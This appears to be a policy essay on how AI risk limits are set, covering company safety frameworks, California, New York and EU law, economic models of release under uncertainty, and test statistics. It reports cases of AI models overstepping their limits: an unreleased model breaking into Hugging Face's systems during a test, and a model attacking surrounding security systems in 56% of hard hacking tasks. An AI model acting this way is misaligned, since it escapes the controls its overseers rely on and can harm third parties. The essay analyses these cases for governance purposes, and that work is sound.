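Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They divided attacks into steps from a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, then asked security experts how a given score on two hacking tests would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Language models acting as experts supplied further estimates. They expressed each estimate as a range and ran simulations that drew values from those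 ranges, so the output is also a range. The results suggest that AI makes attacks more effective, but estimating how test scores relate to real crime still depends on opinion.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts to estimate the overall risk from biological weapons directly instead of step by step. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At face value, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Most of the forecasters did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030, but tests suggested that one had already done so by April 2025. Their estimates of epidemic risk may also be wrong,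 since most of them misjudged a measurable ability by at least five years.

### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI sets out its own policy in the Preparedness Framework and explains how it meets Californian and European requirements in the Frontier Governance Framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

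| Document | Harm that counts | What makes a risk acceptable | Who decides | Can a rival's conduct change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | Yes, OpenAI may relax its safeguards under set conditions |
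| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Residual risk is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin | The company, on the advice of the same safety group and outside experts | The acceptance rules do not provide for it |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | The benefits justify the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and a separate trust | Yes, in either direction |
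| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm from misuse, automated AI research or loss of control | A safety case shows that the risk is manageable | An internal governance body | Yes, its adoption of the measures may depend on other developers |

All four define harm by its severity, but none gives a maximum probability. A developer could claim to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of disaster whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

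OpenAI's two documents also set very different thresholds for harm. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count under the Frontier Governance Framework but would fall far below the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the higher threshold so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that other safety measures cover lesser harms.

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards.

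OpenAI had already stopped some training after a separate incident, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it planned to release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

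On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

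The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of a major product and add protections. But a refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so other layers had to stop those. OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too low, or how likely a severe attack remained with all the layers in place. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether Astra was safe enough, only that it was safer than its predecessor in these tests.

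OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any further large run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The paper treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

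Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues that severe, undetected misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely" to be present throughout a model's behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Regular reporting can thus reveal a rising risk and a missing safeguard, although readers cannot tell from it how much risk "low" allows.

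Anthropic's test of acceptability resembles a drug regulator's in that it weighs benefits against risks. The main difference is that Anthropic sells the product it is assessing. Its February 2026 Risk Report included a section on the benefits of its operating as a leading AI company, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. These may be real benefits, but the company has an interest in rating them highly. Outside review could correct for that. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR did review the section on automated research.

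*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance, and few had said what level of capability would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could improve substantially by copying one another. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But the main gap the paper found remains, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has added a maximum probability of harm.

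### Should a rival's conduct change the limit?

Anthropic's earlier policies dealt with absolute risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026.

Anthropic's reasoning starts from the fact that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to improve its safeguards and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates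 what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations by itself.

This argument assumes that other developers would add more risk if a careful one stopped. Suppose one careful developer contributes 1 unit of risk and two careless ones contribute 4 each, for a total of 9. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it causes the other two to add more than 1 unit between them. They might do so if they gain its customers or no longer face pressure to match its safeguards. But the careful developer's own releases may also push the others to hurry, which would make stopping more beneficial. Anthropic's argument depends on which effect is larger, and no one has measured either.

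Anthropic's promises under the policy depend on where its competitors stand. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay if necessary. The difficult case is a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic then keeps its own plans and says it would strongly consider a pause, but it does not promise to delay.

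Anthropic must meet extra conditions when it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high. It has to compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its contribution to the total is small.

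OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower exception. If a competitor releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

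The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose every company accepts any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 10% would raise the total risk to about 2.6 times the original level (1.1¹⁰), even though every company followed its rule. A limit on absolute risk would stop the rise at some point.

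A fixed baseline reduces this problem. OpenAI compares a novice's abilities with those of someone using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic does something similar for new biological weapons, using the best AI models of 2023. Neither company can argue that its new model adds nothing because last month's models were almost as good. But the companies use these fixed dates to decide whether a model is dangerous. When OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be, its framework requires its safety group to consider the risk from other companies' models, a baseline that changes over time.

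OpenAI's pause gives a little evidence about how acting alone affects a company's competitive position. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage. An analyst told Axios in August that if Anthropic did not pause as well, it would probably reach human-level AI first. Yet OpenAI released Astra and is still among the leading developers, so a company can evidently survive a delay of a few weeks, though it might not survive a delay of a year.

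### The slow harms that fall outside

Company frameworks cover disasters far better than gradual harm, partly because of how companies choose what to track. OpenAI gives a danger its closest attention only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with older tools. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel its severe effects immediately or could not feasibly prevent them once the harm had begun.

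Some slow harms could meet the last criterion if they were irreversible. A gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI probably would not, because hospitals could in principle retrain them, though only if somebody noticed the loss. Slow harms are also hard to measure in the way the criteria require, which is with a test of the model's capabilities that closely tracks the harm, because no test of a model on its own can show what ten years of use will do to a profession.

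A company can remove a harm from its threshold system and still address it in other ways. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but removed it in April 2025. The company said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to study persuasion, prohibit the use of its products for political manipulation, and investigate misuse.

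The Frontier Governance Framework covers the subject again as "harmful manipulation", a risk also named in the European code. OpenAI defines three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release and other measures around the model may work better than testing before release.

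That is a reasonable argument for organised propaganda. A single persuasive message may be harmless, and investigators can recognise the campaign only when they see hundreds of linked accounts sending similar messages. Testers would have no such accounts to examine. But without a threshold, nobody knows what finding would make OpenAI restrict or withdraw a model. The definition also focuses on the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. It might not apply if millions of people gradually came to rely on a chatbot for their political opinions without anyone having planned it.

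Google DeepMind took a different approach in September 2025, when it added a capability threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This shows that a company can at least write a threshold for manipulation, although this one still requires both misuse and severe harm.

Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. The company says it addresses other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. It therefore does not consider slow harms when it formally judges, in each Risk Report, whether the benefits justify the risks.

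### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

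The words "single incident" exclude most of the harm that builds up over time. The earlier chatbot example involved 14,600 serious injuries a year, almost 300 times the Californian figure. None of them would count, because each is a separate event and bad medical advice is not on the list.

SB 53 also lets developers decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own rules or makes false statements about its risks, but the Act gives no official the power to block a release because those rules are too weak.

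New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A court could then have asked whether a release was reasonable, as in a negligence case. The governor agreed to sign the bill only if lawmakers amended it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its threshold of 50 people.

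The European Union uses a broader idea of harm. Its AI Act covers "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, including foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That wording can include slow harms. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

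Under the Code, developers have to define in advance the measurable levels of risk they will accept, usually in terms of capabilities, and explain why each level is acceptable. They also have to add a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back.

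OpenAI left a safety margin when it treated Astra as possibly Critical before it had firm proof. But the Code does not say how large the margin should be, and the developer still proposes the acceptable level of risk. The European Commission can challenge the result and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, so a European developer's judgement is not final, while a Californian developer's largely is.

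No US federal law requires AI companies to get approval before releasing a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers must before selling a medicine. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

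Before a regulator can block a dangerous model, someone must decide what counts as dangerous. If Congress left that undefined, the regulator would face the same choice that companies face now, though without a commercial interest in the answer. The regulator would also rely heavily on the companies' data, since the companies know far more about their models than anyone else.

Some company leaders also want common limits. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build and govern it, and he proposes principles for legislation. In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change as people's own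 abilities grew and confidence in safety improved.

Such an agreement would address the problem in Anthropic's argument, because a company that stopped at a limit would know that its competitors had to stop there too. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it is an even less direct measure of harm than today's capability thresholds. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in hacking ability if developers train one of them further on hacking tasks.

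## Should a system be released while the evidence is incomplete?

A company or regulator that has set a limit on risk may still not know whether a new system is within that limit. If it waits for better evidence, people go without the system's benefits, and some harms may become visible only once people use the system. But if it goes ahead with the release, it may discover a serious harm too late to undo the damage.

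### Why the evidence comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that millions of them would cause.

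Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with his remedies. He wanted decision-makers to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct easily, to keep alternatives available, and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. A hospital that tries a diagnostic AI system on one ward and keeps its specialists can drop the system if it proves harmful, which it could not do if it had dismissed them. Collingridge also warned that competition can reduce the number of alternatives, because rivals all improve the same design.

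The dilemma has been less severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares cases from several decades. Regulators could often control pollution from new technologies because they already knew how the pollutants caused harm. They knew less about the rare disasters they feared in nuclear power and aviation, but a small number of competent organisations ran the equipment and could build in several layers of protection. Control was harder when the harm happened in a way scientists hadn't known about, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It was also harder when the harm depended on how people changed their behaviour, or when the technology had no clear boundaries. The article gives AI as an example of a technology without clear boundaries. Many of AI's slow effects also depend on how people change their behaviour.

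Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) argues that better tests would give policymakers more certainty. Such tests would help most with harms that a test can reveal. They wouldn't shorten a five-year study of how chatbots affect schoolchildren, and the children would be using different chatbots by the time it ended.

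### Expected value and precaution

The usual way to compare choices under uncertainty is to calculate their expected value, which works like expected harm but also counts benefits. A 90% chance of gaining 100 units and a 10% chance of losing 500 have an expected value of 40, so the gamble is better than doing nothing. The method requires probabilities, which for a new technology may be little more than guesses. It also adds one person's gain to another person's loss as though the same person received both.

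Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the precautionary principle as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The principle's weak form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The weak form is compatible with expected value, since a 10% chance of a disaster can justify spending money to prevent it.

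The strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous to show first that it is safe. Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard similarly requires a company to justify leaving out a safeguard. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form, applied consistently, would forbid every option, because doing nothing can also cause serious harm. For example, a regulator that blocks an unproven medical system would have to show that patients are safe without it.

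### The option value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gives a reason for caution that applies even to people who don't mind taking risks. If a decision is irreversible and more information is coming, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both choices open. Economists call this quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Preserving the forest permanently is worth 320 units if its ecological value turns out to be high, but only 60 if it is low. If the government instead preserves the forest for now and decides once it knows the ecological value, it can keep the forest and get 320 if the value is high, or clear the land and get 140 if it is low. The government should therefore clear the forest today only if that is better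 than waiting, which is a stricter test than whether clearing is better than permanent preservation.

Delay gains nothing if nobody can learn anything from it, and it can cause irreversible damage. The OECD points out that governments waiting for better climate science avoid spending money they cannot recover, but warming continues while they wait. Similarly, a useful medical system cannot help patients who die before regulators approve it.

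### A ten-year example

Suppose a new AI system would produce 10 units of benefit a year if everyone used it. There is a 10% chance that it would also cause 60 units of harm a year, which people would discover after one year. The company can release it to everyone immediately, or to 5% of users for the first year and then to everyone if no harm appears. Benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users, and a unit counts the same in every year.

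If the system is harmless, immediate full release produces 100 units over ten years. If it is harmful but the company can withdraw it, full release produces a net loss of 50 units in the first year and nothing afterward. The expected value of full release is therefore 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The small release produces 90.5 units if the system is harmless and a loss of 2.5 if it is harmful, for an expected value of 81.2.

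Now suppose that people who have started using the system cannot stop, perhaps because they no longer have the skills or staff to work without it. Immediate full release has a 10% chance of losing 50 units a year for ten years, and its expected value falls to 40. After a small release, the company can still keep the system from the other 95% of users, which limits the possible loss to 25 units over ten years and gives an expected value of 78.95.

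| First-year choice | Expected value if the company can withdraw the system | Expected value if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 85 | 40 |
| Release to 5%, which is certain to reveal any harm | 81.2 | 78.95 |
| Release to 5%, with a 5% chance of revealing any harm | 76.45 | 38.34 |
| Wait a year, with research that is certain to reveal any harm | 81 | 81 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release to everyone | 76 | 36 |

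The results depend more on whether the system can be withdrawn than on any other assumption here. If it can be withdrawn, the small release is slightly worse than full release, though it would be better if the harm were more than 100 units a year. If it can't be withdrawn, the small release is almost twice as valuable as full release. Waiting a year for conclusive research is then better still, with a quasi-option value of 41 units (81 − 40).

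The figures of 81.2 and 78.95 assume that a release to 5% of users would reveal the harm as reliably as a release to everyone. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people using the system. With a 5% chance of noticing, the company would usually miss the harm and release the system to everyone in the second year. The small release would then be slightly worse than full release even if nobody could withdraw the system, because in that case it is better only if its chance of revealing the harm is above about 9%.

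The chance that releasing a system to 5% of users will reveal a harm depends on the kind of harm. Five percent of a billion users is 50 million people, enough to reveal a common injury if somebody is looking for it. But if the harm comes from most voters relying on the same source of political information, studying 5% of them might reveal almost nothing.

### What delay costs

The small release withholds 9.5 units of benefit in the first year. Since the system is 90% likely to be harmless, the expected loss from this delay is 8.55 units. If withdrawal is possible, the delay prevents an expected 4.75 units of net harm, so the small release is worth 3.8 units less than full release. If withdrawal is impossible, the delay prevents an expected 47.5 units of net harm and is clearly worthwhile.

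The people who would have benefited from a delayed system are hard to identify. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may find out and complain, but someone whose illness the delayed system would have caught never learns what they missed. A regulator is therefore likely to hear more about harmful approvals than about harmful delays. Delay also does the most harm to people with no good alternative, such as those who cannot afford a doctor.

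Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a much larger trade-off, between faster economic growth and the risk of human extinction. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption per person ≤ growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

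By standard estimates, a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, growth divided by risk is 10, which is more than six, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the result is 5, and society should not start at all. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

As people become richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so society should eventually stop using the AI. When it should stop depends on how much people value extra income once they are rich. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls more steeply, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57%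 and a 4% chance of extinction.

Longer lives can justify much more risk than higher incomes can. In a second model, where the danger occurs only once, a 4.9% chance of extinction is acceptable under the steeper assumption in return for 10% growth. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable chance rises to 29%. People alive today would miss out on many years of life if such an AI arrived too late for them.

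Jones does not claim to know whether society should stop developing AI, and the results vary too much to settle the question. In a scenario where AI immediately makes consumption unlimited, giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction far worse, because extinction would leave nobody to recover.

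Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a blog post with almost the same title, adds the option of pausing first. The post, after an error was corrected in August 2025, shows that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### Proof of safety before release

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but no general pause followed.

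The case for this standard is strongest when a release is irreversible. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that the risks then spread internationally and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A developer therefore needs to find any dangerous abilities before publishing the weights.

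Another argument for requiring proof is that companies don't pay for all the harm they cause. In the example where withdrawal is impossible, suppose the company collects all the benefit but pays for only 10 of the 60 units of harm. Immediate full release is then worth 90 to the company and the small release 81.45, so the company would choose full release, even though it is worth 38.95 units less to society than the small release. Bystanders cannot protect themselves by choosing another product. Requiring proof gives the company a reason to investigate harms that it would otherwise ignore.

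Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, similarly conclude that private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it could do. In their model, the technology speeds up growth but may eventually cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best for industries to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. In an illustration with a 20% chance of disaster, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

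This result supports caution but not waiting for proof in every industry, since some industries adopt the technology while the danger is still uncertain. It also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. That assumption may be reasonable for a model's ability to help build weapons, which researchers can study in a laboratory, but it is unrealistic for the effect of ten years of chatbot use on how people form friendships. A regulator that demanded proof about that effect would have to ban the product for at least ten years or allow a large trial, which would itself be a limited release.

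The standard therefore works better for particular harms than for a whole system. A regulator could require strong evidence that a model won't help people make biological weapons, and accept weaker evidence about slow harms that people could still reverse.

### Gradual release so that society learns from use

Gans argues against delay on the grounds that if some harms appear only in use, a society that never releases a system will never learn about them. Laboratory tests can measure a system's direct effects, but they cannot easily show how teachers, students and employers will adapt to one another's use of it. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once it is widespread. Gans adds that evidence of harm from actual use is more likely to lead to a strong regulatory response, because the harm is clearly real.

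Learning from use can justify a release that would otherwise be too dangerous. Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 10 units and a possible harm of 60 in each of two equal periods. If nothing could be learned from use, releasing it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below about 17%. If full use in the first period would reveal the harm, and the company could then withdraw the system, that limit would rise to about 29%. Between the two limits, the first period would produce an expected loss, but the information gained would be worth more than the loss.

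By itself, this argument favors releasing a system widely and quickly. The case for gradual release, which OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", also depends on limiting the damage while people learn. Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, a regulator that expects the system to be beneficial should start more slowly because of what it might learn. A regulator that expects the system to be harmful may have reason to allow some use instead of none. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend a cautious, graduated rollout to study effects on mental health, which they compare to a clinical trial.

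Late harms are the main difficulty. Suppose any harm in the ten-year example begins immediately but takes five years to discover. A one-year release to 5% of users would not reveal it, so the company would expand the system even if it were harmful. If the company can eventually withdraw the system, the one-year restriction is worth 61.2 units, less than the 65 from immediate full release. Keeping the system at 5% for all five years is worth only 46, because most people would go without a probably harmless product for half the decade. If withdrawal is impossible, the five-year restriction is worth 44.75, compared with 40 for immediate full release. In this example, waiting long enough to detect a slow harm is therefore worthwhile only if the company could not withdraw the system.

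A limited release also doesn't always limit harm to bystanders. If 5% of users can use a system that writes convincing scams, a few criminals among them could send those scams to millions of people outside the trial.

Gradual release works only if the company is willing to stop, and after a year its customers, revenue and competitors will make stopping harder. Collingridge's dilemma can therefore arise during a trial, even one that involves only a small share of the public.

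### Resilience instead of prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that policymakers should concentrate on making society resilient, meaning able to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can keep working after a cyberattack, whether or not the attackers used AI.

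Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. According to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, they contrast such estimates with those of insurers, who have data on past losses. If the 10% in the ten-year example were really 1% or 30%, the best choice could change. At 1%, immediate full release is worth 94 units even if nobody can withdraw the system, compared with 89.35 for the small release. At 30%, immediate full release is worth −80, compared with 55.85 for the small release.

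Some preparation is useful at any of these probabilities, such as fixing software faster, protecting democratic institutions and keeping experienced staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures to control a future superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. For example, allowing only a few companies to build advanced AI would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same systems.

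This argument depends partly on society having time to adapt. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots within a few years, but schools, hospitals and courts may take much longer to reorganise around them. Society could therefore adapt too slowly to widespread chatbot use even if it has enough time to adapt to changes in these institutions.

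Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made resilience a separate research priority in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. Resilience also protects people who never use AI, and it helps against systems from careless developers and foreign companies that a national regulator cannot control. But the public may have to pay for it while AI companies keep the profits. Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rule out laws against current harms such as deepfakes, so a government could pursue both resilience and such laws.

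Preparation makes the timing of a release matter less. Suppose it reduced the possible harm in the ten-year example from 60 units a year to 20. Even if nobody could withdraw the system, immediate full release would be worth 80 and the small release 80.95, so starting small would have almost no advantage. Gans likewise finds that when society learns from use and can reverse adoption, reducing the damage makes it less valuable to learn about the harm early.

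Resilience cannot help with a harm that leaves nobody able to recover, such as extinction. Slow harms can also weaken resilience before anyone notices. For example, a hospital may plan to return to human diagnosis if its AI system fails, but after ten years few of its doctors may have enough practice to do the work.

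## How much can a clean test record rule out?

The choice between a full release, a small release and a delay depends on how likely a system is to cause harm. Before release, most of the evidence for that likelihood comes from tests. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test conversations with a new chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. Even if the tests perfectly resemble real use, the chatbot could still give thousands of dangerous answers a day once it is in wide use.

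### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single conversation produces a dangerous answer. The chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a clean record would take a great deal of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, so they look for the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

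p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000. For a system that handles a billion conversations a day, that record is compatible with up to 30,000 dangerous failures a day.

The true failure rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. It could also be higher, because even if the true rate were exactly 3 in 100,000, about one developer in 20 would still get a clean record. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the limit to 46,000 failures a day. A single failure in the 100,000 tests would raise the 95% bound to about 4.7 in 100,000.

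Ten times as many clean tests lower the upper bound on the failure rate only tenfold. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests, which is as many conversations as users have in three days. A person or an automatic grader also has to check every answer. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles.

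The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the developer reaches 100,000 tests by asking 10,000 questions ten times each. If each question either always causes a failure or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3 in 10,000.

Asking each question only once can also miss harmful answers, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always used the most likely next word. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

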